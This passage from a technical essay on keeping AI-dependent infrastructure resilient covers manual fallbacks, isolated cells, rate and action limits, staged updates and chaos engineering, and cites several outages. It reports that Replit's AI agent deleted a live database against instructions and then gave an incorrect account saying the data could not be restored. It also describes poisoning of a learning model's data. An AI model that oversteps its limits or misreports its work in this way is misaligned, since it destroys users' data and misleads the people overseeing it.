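Automation bias is a different problem, because a person can have the skill to spot an error and still not use it. A reliable AI makes this worse. If it gives one bad recommendation in 1,000 and a supervisor reviews 50 a shift, the supervisor gets a bad one about once every 20 shifts. Approving every recommendation would be right 99.9% of the time and would be the quickest way to work.

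### Whether manual takeover is realistic

Manual operation is most worth keeping where people can still do the job at a useful speed. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of several Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to customers. Crews drove to the substations, operated the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. This required breakers that worked without the computers and staff who knew how to operate those breakers manually.

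Regular periods without AI maintain staff's skill at manual operation and provide a way to measure it. Suppose AI dispatch saves the invented grid operator 2,000 euros an hour compared with manual dispatch. Four hours of manual work a month would cost 96,000 euros a year, which is little for a company that supplies a whole region. Staff could start on mild days, with the AI running in the background in case they make a mistake, and practise for harder days in a simulator.

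In hospitals, practicing without AI puts patients at risk. Going by the Norwegian figures, an inexperienced doctor working without AI finds polyps in about eight fewer patients per 100 than with it, while an experienced doctor finds about as many either way. Days without AI are therefore least risky for patients when the doctor is experienced. Trainees also need unassisted practice, but a senior colleague should probably watch the screen with them.

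Drills can also keep people alert. Airport security services add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage so that screeners regularly have something to find. A bank could similarly insert known errors into the recommendations its staff review, as long as the system removes them before anyone acts on them.

The opposing view is that many systems are too fast or too complex for a person to take over. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay between a car and an assistant abroad at 250 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 7 metres in the time a signal takes to go there and back, not counting the assistant's reaction time. An assistant can therefore advise a stationary car but could not reliably brake for a child. On a grid with thousands of batteries and solar panels, control room staff could not calculate every instruction by hand, however often they practised.

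The crash of Air France flight 447 can be used to argue both for and against relying on people as a backstop. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The surprised pilots stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later. Better training in manual flying at high altitude might have saved it. But the accident also shows that it is unreasonable to expect people to resolve a confusing situation when they are given control with almost no warning.

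The disagreement is mostly about split-second control, so it is smaller than it seems. An automatic fallback has to cover the first seconds or minutes, and people can then make slower decisions, such as which districts to supply first or whether to suspend a service. In San Francisco, somebody needed to recognise during the afternoon that the outage was becoming too large for the remote assistants and withdraw the fleet before five o'clock, which did not require anyone to take the wheel of 829 cars.

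Drills should therefore test whether there are enough people, as well as how skilled they are. An exercise with one stalled robotaxi would go smoothly, because a queue forms only when hundreds of cars need help at once. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace infrastructure staff, which would leave fewer people to intervene. If manual dispatch in the invented region takes twelve people and the operator has kept three, a realistic drill will reveal the shortage within an hour. The operator can then hire more staff or prepare a cruder manual mode that three people can run, such as repeating the previous day's schedule and correcting it by telephone.

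## Containing a failure through isolation, limits and staged updates

Three people who can dispatch power by hand could probably run one district of the invented region, but not every district at once. Whether a backstop works depends partly on how much fails at the same time. Engineers can limit how much fails together by dividing a service into separate parts, restricting how each part can affect the others, and changing only a few parts at a time.

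### Cells that share nothing

A *cell* is a complete copy of a service that serves only some of its customers. If a company divides its customers evenly among ten cells, a full disk or a wrong setting in one cell affects a tenth of them. Unlike a standby copy, a cell doesn't take over when another one fails. The cells are always separate, so this protection needs no trigger and still works if an alarm is missed.

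Dividing a service into isolated cells requires extra equipment. Suppose each of ten cells receives 100 requests a second on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and demand varies independently between them. To cover demand three standard deviations above average, each cell needs room for 130 requests a second, or 1,300 in total. A single shared pool would need room for only 1,095, because some customers are usually quiet while others are busy. The cells therefore need about 19% more capacity than the pool.

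Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides its services into regions, which work as very large cells. In October 2025 its DynamoDB database failed in one of them, Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. But customers of Redshift, another AWS database, could not log in with certain credentials in any region, because a defect made the software look up user groups in Northern Virginia. Regions are also so large that losing even one can do a lot of damage. The failure crippled the messaging app Signal for hours, as Heise's *AWS Outage* reports.

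An operator that uses separate cells should look for anything the cells still share, such as a login service, a settings file or a weather feed.

### Circuit breakers and rate limits

A software *circuit breaker* sits between one program and another that it calls. If too many calls fail or take too long, say half of them within 30 seconds, the breaker stops sending calls. The first program then immediately gets an error or an older stored answer instead of waiting. After a pause, the breaker lets a few test calls through and reconnects if they succeed. But it sometimes cuts off a service that was only briefly slow, and a stored answer becomes less accurate as it ages.

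An ordinary circuit breaker reacts to missing answers but not to wrong ones. During the AWS outage, the website where customers report problems switched to another region, as designed. It was also designed to bypass the account information system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. An ordinary breaker would also let through a forecast of 7,600 megawatts on an 8,000-megawatt evening, so a breaker for AI outputs has to compare the answer with something else.

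A *rate limit* caps how many requests a program accepts in a given time and refuses or delays the rest. In the US ground stop, a cap on connection attempts from any single site would probably have kept the flood of messages out of the rest of the network. The right cap is hard to choose because a real emergency also produces unusual traffic. If a limit treats every request alike, an urgent call from a hospital may wait behind routine meter readings.

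### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some overloads continue after the fault that triggered them is gone, because a feedback loop keeps the system overloaded. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls these *metastable failures*.

The most familiar loop is a retry storm. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Any program that gets no answer in time tries three more times. A fault stops the service for a minute, so every request fails and retries raise the load from 800 requests a second to 3,200. When the fault ends, the service processes 1,000 a second again, but the queue is now so long that each answer arrives after the program has stopped waiting for it. Every request therefore still fails, and retries keep the load at 3,200.

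To break this loop, staff have to keep new requests below 250 a second until the queue clears, because each one may arrive four times. That limit is less than a third of the load the service handled easily an hour earlier. It is easier to prevent the loop by having the calling programs limit their retries to 10% of their new requests. The load then cannot exceed 880 requests a second, and the service recovers without help. A service that never received more than 250 new requests a second would also recover, but three-quarters of its capacity would go unused on ordinary days.

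ziyueqiu, in *MetastableFailure (OSDI 22) 论文阅读*, summarises a survey of real incidents, in which retry rules were by far the most common reason that failures persisted. AI agents could make retries harder to limit, because an agent may respond to one failed request by trying several other services. A limit would then have to cover all of the agent's traffic, not just its repeated requests.

The AWS outage began with a different fault. AWS updates the network addresses of its database automatically. One program writes plans, which are lists of current addresses, and three copies of another program put them into effect. The copies run independently at separate locations, so that one can fail without stopping the updates. The fault developed in four steps:

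1. One copy began to apply a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and started to delete obsolete ones.
3. The delayed copy, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan as obsolete. This left the database's address blank, and none of the copies could repair it.

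Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours after the failure began. The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m.

Retry loops and backlogs took up most of the remaining time. AWS's management software can start new virtual machines on a physical server only while it holds a current "lease" with that server, which it renews every few minutes. The leases had expired during the database failure. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the management computers, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy throughout.

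Then an automatic protection took healthy equipment out of service. New virtual machines started before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks although nothing was wrong with them. They passed as the settings arrived, but some alternated between failing and passing. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, which triggered automatic switching away from entire locations. Connection errors fell only after engineers turned off this switching at 9:36 a.m.

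Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause of such a failure, because many different triggers can start the same loop. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, found this uncontroversial in a blog post about the paper. AWS has acted on both the trigger and the loop. It stopped the address automation worldwide until it could fix the timing fault, and it promised to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue. It also promised to cap how much capacity a load balancer, which divides traffic between machines, can remove when health checks fail.

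Such failures are rare. According to *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud provider, existing protections prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. This is an insider's judgement, but a plausible one, since most faults never become news. Finding a feedback loop before it causes an outage is harder, and Bronson and colleagues described a systematic defence against unknown loops as an open problem.

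### Limits on what an AI agent can change

AWS's planned cap applies to conventional automation, but the same idea suits AI agents. An *action limit* restricts how much an agent can change in a given time, and a *permission limit* restricts which systems it can change. When an agent requests more than a limit allows, the software blocks the request or sends it to a person for approval. These limits slow routine work, and the person may be unavailable in an emergency.

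These limits have to work outside the agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the live database after he told it to change nothing. It then generated an incorrect message that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction depended on how the agent interpreted it. Withholding the password to the live database would have prevented the deletion under any interpretation.

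No essential service depended on Lemkin's application, so the case demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often agents cause outages. A company that runs agents in infrastructure could give each one a separate login that expires after the task and works in only one cell. An agent that restarts servers might be allowed to restart five an hour. If 50 servers really need restarting, someone has to approve the other 45 or wait nine hours for the agent to restart them.

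### Load shedding, grid islands and trading halts

On a power grid, some limits act faster than any person could. *Load shedding* cuts off some customers before a shortage makes power stations shut down. In continental Europe, relays (automatic switches) at substations start cutting customers off when the frequency falls to about 49 hertz. Only customers in the chosen areas lose power. If those areas contain solar panels, disconnecting them also removes generation the grid needs.

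*Islanding* divides a grid into parts that run separately. Relays open the connecting lines when a disturbance would otherwise pull both sides down. Each island then has to match its own generation and demand:

| | Generation | Demand | After the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5,000 MW | 4,000 MW | must reduce generation by 1,000 MW |
| South | 3,000 MW | 4,000 MW | must cut off 1,000 MW of customers |
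| Joined | 8,000 MW | 8,000 MW | – |

Splitting this grid guarantees an outage of 1,000 megawatts to avoid a possible one of 8,000. If both outages would last equally long, splitting reduces the average loss whenever the chance of a total blackout is above 12.5%. An operator that mainly wants to limit the worst loss would split at a lower probability. Engineers have to decide in advance when to split, because the relays have only seconds or less to act. Rejoining the islands takes longer, since staff must first match frequency and voltage between them.

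Stock exchanges contain failures by pausing trading rather than by isolating parts of the market. In the United States, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply late in the session. A pause gives people time to check whether the news is real and whether their software is working. This would help if many firms' trading systems made the same mistake, but it also prevents investors who urgently need cash from selling.

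A trading halt can provoke the selling it is meant to calm. In January 2016 China introduced halts triggered by market falls of 5% and 7%. They closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended them that week. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before the next halt could stop them. Trading AIs could learn to do the same, so thresholds probably work best when prices rarely approach them and the gaps between them are wide.

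### Updating a thousand sites in stages

Cells and limits reduce the damage from a fault in one place, but a software update can put the same fault in every cell at once. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a defective configuration file to Windows computers around the world at the same time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't run long enough to receive the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand.

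Customers could already delay new versions of CrowdStrike's main program, but not these files, which CrowdStrike sent out quickly because they helped the program recognise new attacks. The company later began releasing them in stages too. The flaw crashed computers almost immediately, so testing the update on a small group of computers for even a few minutes would have exposed it.

Flaws that appear more slowly take more sites or more time to detect. Suppose an operator has 1,000 sites, and an update contains a flaw that appears at 5% of updated sites per hour. If the operator updates *n* sites and watches them for an hour, the chance of seeing the flaw is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

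| Sites updated | Chance of seeing the flaw within an hour | Average number of sites that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50 |

A one-hour trial at ten sites is more likely to miss this flaw than to find it. Watching the ten sites for ten hours is as likely to reveal it as watching 100 for one hour, provided that the hours are independent. The operator could also update ten sites, wait an hour, extend the update to 100, wait another hour, and then update the rest, stopping if any site failed. An update with this flaw would reach all 1,000 sites only about once in 280 times. If failures are counted for an hour at each stage, fewer than four sites would fail on average, compared with 50 in the first hour if all received the update at once.

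The delay can cause harm when the update fixes a dangerous flaw. If attackers are already exploiting a security hole, 900 sites remain vulnerable while the operator watches the first 100. The operator might then shorten the stages, but skipping them altogether would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the flaw can appear in any hour. If it appears only under a peak load that occurs in one hour out of 1,000, watching 100 sites for an hour has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and watching them for a week has about a 15% chance. Adding sites hardly helps, because the peak occurs at all of them at the same time. If the peak comes after the rollout is complete, every site will have the flaw.

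### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Microsoft's faulty July fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble on the gateway servers that connect customers to their email. Even a release spread over several weeks would probably not have revealed the flaw.

The fix caused *lock contention*, in which many processes wait for the same resource and the server eventually stops responding. More processor cores make this worse. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores. The tests therefore missed the combination of new hardware and heavy traffic that caused the failure.

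According to Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect was triggered by a combination of reduced capacity, Teams traffic that had moved to the same gateways, and the daily North American peak, all within normal operating limits. The preliminary report, as summarised in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated fault the day before, whereas the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. If the final version is right, Microsoft could have postponed the maintenance once the Teams traffic arrived, about 15 hours before the outage.

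When 14% of servers are missing, each of the others has to carry about 16% more traffic. When some of the remaining servers stopped responding, the system automatically moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed in the same way. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped. Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region did not work, and Office Watch notes that Microsoft had not yet explained why. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports a public apology from Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, who blamed "three main factors", including the defect.

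The overload spread between working connections, as in the example of the joined power grids. Capping each server's traffic at the highest level Microsoft had tested on that type of machine might have stopped it. Some customers would have lost access to their email at the peak, but the servers would have kept working for the others. On other days, the cap would turn away traffic that the servers could have handled.

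Recovery was slow for two reasons. Waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as it restarted, much as expired leases overloaded AWS's management software. The usual ways of undoing an update were also little use against one that was months old, so Microsoft's engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code. They began installing it at 7:20 a.m. UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started, and brought servers back in batches, beginning with the Asia-Pacific region. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption ended at 4:10 p.m. on 13 November, and some repairs will continue into 2027.

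Customers couldn't avoid the gateway because Exchange Online, the email service, is too large to switch to another route. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery was also delayed during the outage, and some users could skip a check on suspicious links. The first notice to customers came about 20 minutes late. A hospital or bank that relied on Microsoft's email to coordinate its response would have needed another channel from the start.

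Season could matter for an AI system the way peak traffic did at Microsoft. If the hypothetical grid operator installs a new forecasting model in May, staged updates over the summer won't test it on a cold evening. Engineers can first run it on data from past winters, but that data won't include every combination of weather and demand. They should also keep the old model ready to run, with its data feeds intact, for at least a year.

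### When isolation blocks help

Separation also blocks useful exchanges between systems. Two separate power grids that must each survive the loss of a 1,000-megawatt power station need 1,000 megawatts of reserve each. If they connect, they can share a single 1,000-megawatt reserve, as long as both stations don't fail at the same time. If the grids stay separate, customers pay for the second reserve every year, even if the disaster that separation is meant to prevent never happens.

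Hospitals face a similar choice when their computer systems are attacked. In May 2021 Ireland's public health service shut down all its computer systems to contain a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock files and demand money. Doctors went back to paper, even in hospitals the attackers had not reached, and hospitals cancelled many patients' appointments. Without access to records, a doctor may prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. The shutdown was defensible, but it caused immediate harm, and nobody can measure exactly how much further the attack would have spread without it.

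As a compromise, systems can stay connected in normal operation and separate in an emergency. This keeps most of the benefit of connection, but the barrier has to work when someone needs it, and Microsoft's did not. Operators can find a broken barrier beforehand only by closing it on purpose under controlled conditions.

Engineers can also make separation less disruptive. Each hospital could keep a local copy of its patients' allergies and medicines, refreshed every night, so that an emergency disconnection leaves doctors with data at most a day old. Power grids can connect through direct-current links, which carry only the amount of power that operators set. The grids can then share reserves up to that amount without sharing a frequency. Such links need expensive converter stations, and a region in trouble cannot draw more than they carry. But a limited connection is often better than having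 to choose between a full connection and none. This applies to AI systems too. A bank could let its fraud model read a shared list of suspicious accounts without letting other banks' software freeze accounts automatically.

### Limits for the invented grid operator

The operator could add these limits against a repeat of the wrong forecast and of the blackout that followed the lightning strike:

| Mechanism | Trigger | Action | Cost |
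|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker on the forecast | The AI and an estimate from local thermometers differ by more than 200 MW | Use the higher figure and alert staff | Some power stations start unnecessarily |
| Action limit on the AI | Instructions would change total output by more than 200 MW in 15 minutes | Ask staff to approve the excess | A slower response to a sudden shortage |
| Rate limit on meter readings | The telecom network comes back after an outage | Accept the newest readings first and older ones gradually | Gaps in the records for some hours |
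| Protected load shedding | The frequency falls too low | Cut off listed districts, but never lines that supply exchanges or hospitals | Other customers lose power more often |

The protected list is probably the best value. The separate power lines to the exchanges cost money, but the list stops load shedding from disabling the telecom network. The action limit is high enough for an ordinary evening, when demand rises by 500 megawatts an hour, or 125 megawatts in 15 minutes. But it is too low for the much larger correction the grid needed within seconds of the lightning strike, so the automatic reserves must be exempt.

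The operator could also divide dispatch among four districts of 2,000 megawatts, each with its own AI, while leaving the power lines connected. A new version could then run one district for a winter before the other three received it. If it underestimated demand by 5%, that district would be 100 megawatts short, and the region's 300 megawatts of fast reserves could cover the gap. If all four districts ran the new version, or their AIs relied on the same faulty weather feed, they would be 400 megawatts short together, and some customers would lose power.

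## Getting stronger from stress

The new limits in the invented region would make another wrong forecast less harmful, but the AI would be just as likely to produce one. The operator gains from the bad evening only if it changes its system because of what happened and the changed system does better in the next cold spell. Such a change can start with a fault engineers cause on purpose, a real incident or near miss, or an AI that adapts while it runs.

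Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026), in *Beyond Resilience*, measure the improvement by comparing the system before and after the change:

gain = changed system's performance under a stressor − original system's performance under the same stressor.

The change might be a new rule, a retuned controller or a different network layout. A restart that only restores service has a gain of zero because it leaves the system unchanged. Flowerday and colleagues add that the change should help against a whole class of stressors. A fix that fits only one evening's events could do well in a replay of that evening but be useless on the next.

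### Causing faults on purpose

Netflix popularized fault injection. After the company moved to Amazon's cloud, its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen virtual machines in the live service during working hours, when staff were there to respond. Netflix then built similar tools, known together as the Simian Army. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering, the usual term for fault injection in live services, to these tools.

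A full test has six steps, shown here with Netflix's later practice:

1. Engineers state the behaviour they expect. Netflix watched how many customers started a video each second, which should hardly change if a minor component fails.
2. They limit the affected area. Netflix sent a small share of its traffic to a copy of the service with the fault and an equal share to a copy without it.
3. They cause the fault, for example by making the service that recommends films answer slowly.
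4. They compare the two copies, and stop early if customers suffer too much.
5. They repair the weakness they found.
6. They repeat the test on the repaired system.

Limiting the affected area keeps the harm from an unexpected fault tolerable. If a fault would stop a tenth of customers from starting a video but only 1% of traffic is exposed to it, one customer in 1,000 is unable to start one.

Amazon's DynamoDB database failed in Northern Virginia in September 2015, as it did again ten years later. Netflix reported only a brief disruption in 2015, which it credited to having practised moving all its traffic out of a region. This is the company's own account of one event, and Netflix needed the spare capacity in other regions as much as the practice. A failed test is also more dangerous on a power grid, where it could cut off a hospital, than at Netflix, where it interrupts a customer's film.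 Jin and Lee therefore recommend simulations and small-scale trials for critical systems.

A test only measures a weakness unless someone repairs it and tests again. Flowerday and colleagues write that "chaos engineering is the verb", while antifragility is the noun. Recent experiments on AI agents mostly measure weaknesses without repairing them and retesting.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. To choose realistic faults, the researchers collected problem reports from 1,774 public software projects. They then placed a program between the agents and the tools. The program sometimes returned an error message, or altered, delayed or dropped an answer. Explicit errors made up 71% of these faults, and wrong or malformed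 answers with no error message made up 19%.

The experiment covered 25 tasks, two model sizes and three agent frameworks (software that lets a model plan and call tools). Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. About 93% of the runs still finished without crashing or running out of time, so an operator who counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage.

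The 120-billion-parameter model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model. It also finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), though that difference could be chance. Iannillo and colleagues suggest that the framework's error handling matters more than model size, though they call their evidence suggestive.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of faults in ordinary use. About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, because people seldom report a problem that goes away by itself. If a tool is permanently broken, the best an agent can do may be to report that it can't finish the task, which is unlikely to raise its score for completing tasks. The score also came from another language model.

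The test also revealed a weakness that the faults had not caused. In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, an agent gave a plausible answer with almost no evidence from its tools. Agents did the same in 21 of the matching runs without faults. An engineer could act on this finding, for instance by rejecting any answer that cites no tool result. Iannillo and colleagues did not repair the agents and test them again, so the experiment gives no evidence that the test led to stronger agents.

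*When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) comes a little closer. It describes a method for finding the kinds of stress that might benefit a team of agents, and suggests how a system could use them. For example, the agents could debate when sources conflict, or split up the task when the input is too large. Whether this would improve later answers is still an open question.

### Learning from incidents and near misses

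On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly on that part of the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, exists largely because of that crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics confidentially report mistakes and close calls to NASA. Analysts remove the names, warn the FAA or a manufacturer about urgent hazards, and add the reports to a public database. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, which gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. Because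 reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often a hazard occurs. NASA also cannot order anyone to fix a hazard.

Near misses are valuable because they are more common than outages. Suppose that one near miss in 50 becomes an outage, and that an operator has four near misses a year. It would have an outage about once every 12 years but a chance to learn every three months. If 20 such operators shared their reports, each could learn from 80 near misses a year. The benefit depends on how staff interpret the near misses, since they can mistake a line that almost overloaded for proof that the safety margin works.

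AI has nothing as complete. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies mostly on press reports, so it is better at recording a chatbot's offensive answer than a bad forecast that a control room corrected in time. Mandatory reports, such as those US regulators require after certain automated-vehicle crashes, cover events the press would miss. They record the place, the injuries and whether the automation was on, but usually not the sensor data or the software's calculations that an engineer at another company would need. Jin and Lee propose an AI version of the public list of known software vulnerabilities, so that developers can check their systems against each new entry. They acknowledge that failure logs often contain private details, and that publishing a weakness may help attackers before everyone has fixed it.

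A report improves safety only if several people act on it. Somebody has to notice the problem, report it, find the cause, change the design and check that the change works. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of problems lead to a working fix (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Recent failures show how each step can go wrong:

| Step | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Notice | Iannillo and colleagues' agents finished most runs, so counting finished tasks would have hidden the poor answers. |
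| Report | Cruise's first report to the US road safety regulator on a 2023 robotaxi crash left out the most serious part. |
| Find the cause | A router installation in Arkansas failed three weeks before the US ground stop, and nobody found the hidden incompatibility. |
| Change the design | San Francisco's dispatchers could not get an effective answer from Waymo's hotline in June 2025, and the hotline was overloaded again that December. |
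| Check the change | Microsoft's July 2026 fix contained the bug that brought down Microsoft 365 in November. |

In the Cruise case, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over as designed, dragging her about six metres. The crash report did not mention the dragging. Once regulators knew about it, Cruise updated the software in 950 cars to make them stay still after such a crash. Other companies could learn from this too, because pulling over is a common safe state for automated cars.

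A design change usually lasts longer than a warning, because a warning helps only those who read and remember it. In the month of the TWA crash, the FAA ordered airlines to install devices that alert pilots when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. These devices also protect crews who have never heard of the crash.

### Traffic controllers that adapt

Most antifragility experiments on AI that adapts to disruption concern road traffic. As more cars enter a city centre, more trips finish each hour, but only up to a critical number of cars. Beyond that number, cars slow each other down so much that fewer trips finish. Perimeter control uses traffic lights around the centre to hold cars outside before this happens.

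Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024), in *Antifragile perimeter control*, trained a controller by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts to the score it receives. They made two main changes to an ordinary learning controller: they added data on how fast traffic is building up and how quickly that rate is changing, and they rewarded the controller for keeping a margin below the critical number.

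Each simulation covered 75 rush hours, and the first 50 were normal. Over the last 25, the researchers steadily increased demand by up to 12,000 vehicles, about a third of the normal number, or reduced the centre's capacity by up to 30%. The controller faced each disruption before training on it, so each test was harder than anything it had learned from. In further tests, the disruptions grew irregularly. The researchers ran each simulation 25 times and compared the controller with the ordinary learning controller and with methods that plan ahead using a mathematical model of traffic.

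The table shows how much less time vehicles spent on the roads during the largest disruption. Part of the last column comes from dividing the published percentages.

| Disruption | Compared with ordinary learning | Compared with the best model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Extra demand | 27.6% less | 17% less |
| Extra demand, growing irregularly | 22.6% less | 12% less |
| Lost capacity | 41.9% less | 15% less |
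| Lost capacity, growing irregularly | 28.1% less | 8% less |

These results assume perfect data on every driver's origin and destination. With the data a city could realistically collect, the advantage over ordinary learning was 8.4% for extra demand and 25.8% for lost capacity.

The controller did not gain from disruption. Vehicles still spent more time on the roads as the disruptions grew, though the increase was smaller than with the other methods. Sun and colleagues measured this pattern by the skewness of the total times across the 25 disruptions. A positive value means that delays accelerate as disruptions grow, and an antifragile system would need a negative one. Under extra demand, their controller scored 0.43, against 0.84 for ordinary learning and 0.86 for the model-based method. Under lost capacity, they report 0.54 in one place and 0.46 in another, with the other methods at about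 1. They call the controller "relatively" antifragile and acknowledge that full antifragility may be impossible, because roads have a fixed capacity.

Gridlock can also look like an improvement when measured by skewness. Once traffic stops completely, delays grow at a steady rate and skewness falls towards zero. When lost capacity grew irregularly, the ordinary controller's skewness peaked at 0.96, then fell to 0.75 as the network became gridlocked. That is almost the same as the antifragile controller's 0.73, although vehicles spent far longer on the roads under the ordinary controller.

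Much of the advantage seems to come from better information. The ordinary controller relied on an estimate of normal demand, so it began letting cars in again after the usual peak even when the centre was still too full. The reward for keeping a margin contributed little. Under the largest loss of capacity, total time was only about 3% higher without the reward, but 26% higher when the reward was too large.

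Learning mattered too. At a quarter of the learning speed, total time under the largest extra demand more than doubled. The controller may have learned less from the disruptions, or it may not have finished learning normal traffic. Sun and colleagues do not report a comparison with a copy that stopped learning after the 50 normal rush hours, which would distinguish between these explanations.

They also tested the controller in a simulation using traffic data from Zurich, where the largest real surge was 24.5% above the previous year's average. The controller again did better than the other methods. Huawei, which employs one of the researchers, paid for most of the work.

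An earlier traffic controller, described in *Antifragile Control Systems* (2022), treats traffic lights as a network of oscillators that adjust their rhythms to each other. A review, *Antifragility as a complex system’s response to perturbations, volatility, and time* (Axenie, López-Corona et al., 2023), reports that the controller achieved statistically significant gains as disruptions grew. The review gives no figures, and "gains" may again mean smaller losses than another controller's. Field evidence may come from AntifragiCity, an EU-funded research project. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project will work with citizens in Larisa, Odessa and Bratislava on measures such as traffic management that adjusts to disruptions.

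There is less evidence from power systems. Jin's slides, *Robustness → Antifragility*, describe a method that learns from many related tasks and can then adapt quickly to a new one while staying within safety limits. One application is deciding which customers to reconnect first after a blackout. Another system in the slides detected about 85% of previously unseen attacks in data from industrial control systems, without labelled examples of those attacks. That result shows how well the system copes with a new attack, but doesn't show whether it improves after one.

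Flowerday and colleagues analysed attacks on a test rig that connects real industrial controllers to simulated power generation. The readings tended to stray less from normal over successive attacks, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Flowerday and colleagues do not count this as proof of gain from stress. The trend could reflect learning, or the later attacks may simply have been milder or have hit other equipment.

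### Limits of learning while in service

An AI that adapts in service learns most from what happens most often. If a severe winter blackout has a 5% chance each year, an operator has a 60% chance of seeing none in ten years. During that time, the AI may learn from thousands of ordinary days that a smaller reserve is enough.

Attackers can also poison the data an AI learns from. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launching it because users had taught it to post racist messages. An attack on a grid could be slower. Suppose a model moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each day's readings, and an attacker makes the meters report 100 megawatts too little. The forecast falls by 10 megawatts on the first day and by a total of 65 after ten days. A filter that rejects daily forecast changes above 20 megawatts would accept every one of these changes.

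New learning can erase old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same internal numbers for many skills, so months of training on summer demand can make its winter forecasts worse. Engineers reduce this by mixing old examples with new ones, but doing so can slow adaptation. In the traffic experiments, the controller's results became temporarily more fragile soon after the disruptions began. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on calm and disrupted traffic together was partly responsible.

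Each update also weakens the evidence that the system is safe, because earlier tests covered a different version. If a daily forecast has to run for 3,000 days without a serious failure to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, a model that changes every week can't meet that standard, because each version runs for only seven days. The evidence for a separately verified fallback controller still holds after these updates.

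Even a perfect learner cannot adapt to arbitrary change. One of the results that Jin cites puts a number on this limit. Over *T* decisions, an adversary can force a total regret (extra loss compared with the best decisions) of at least roughly

√(*T*(1 + *V*)),

where *V* measures how far the best decision moves in total. If it never moves, 10,000 decisions cost a regret of about 100, or 0.01 each. If it moves by one unit every time, they cost about 10,000, or 1 each, and more practice does not reduce this. A simple case is a grid in which a daily coin toss decides which of two settings is right. Any method picks the wrong one half the time, even after a hundred years.

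Real demand is more predictable than a coin flip. Jin points out that changes outside the algorithm can help too, such as reading the sensors more often. A grid operator that gets a temperature reading every ten minutes instead of every three hours faces less unexpected change.

### Learning offline and releasing through a gate

Freezing the AI for good is not a solution either, because the world it was trained for changes. Jin and Lee warn that a system's ability to cope with new situations can waste away if nobody challenges it. A sensible compromise is to let the AI learn outside the live system and to release the result only after it passes a set of tests:

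1. The live system records its inputs, outputs and errors but does not change itself.
2. Staff check the records, for example by adding the unmet demand that meters cannot show.
3. Engineers train a new version on the checked records and on older examples, including past emergencies.
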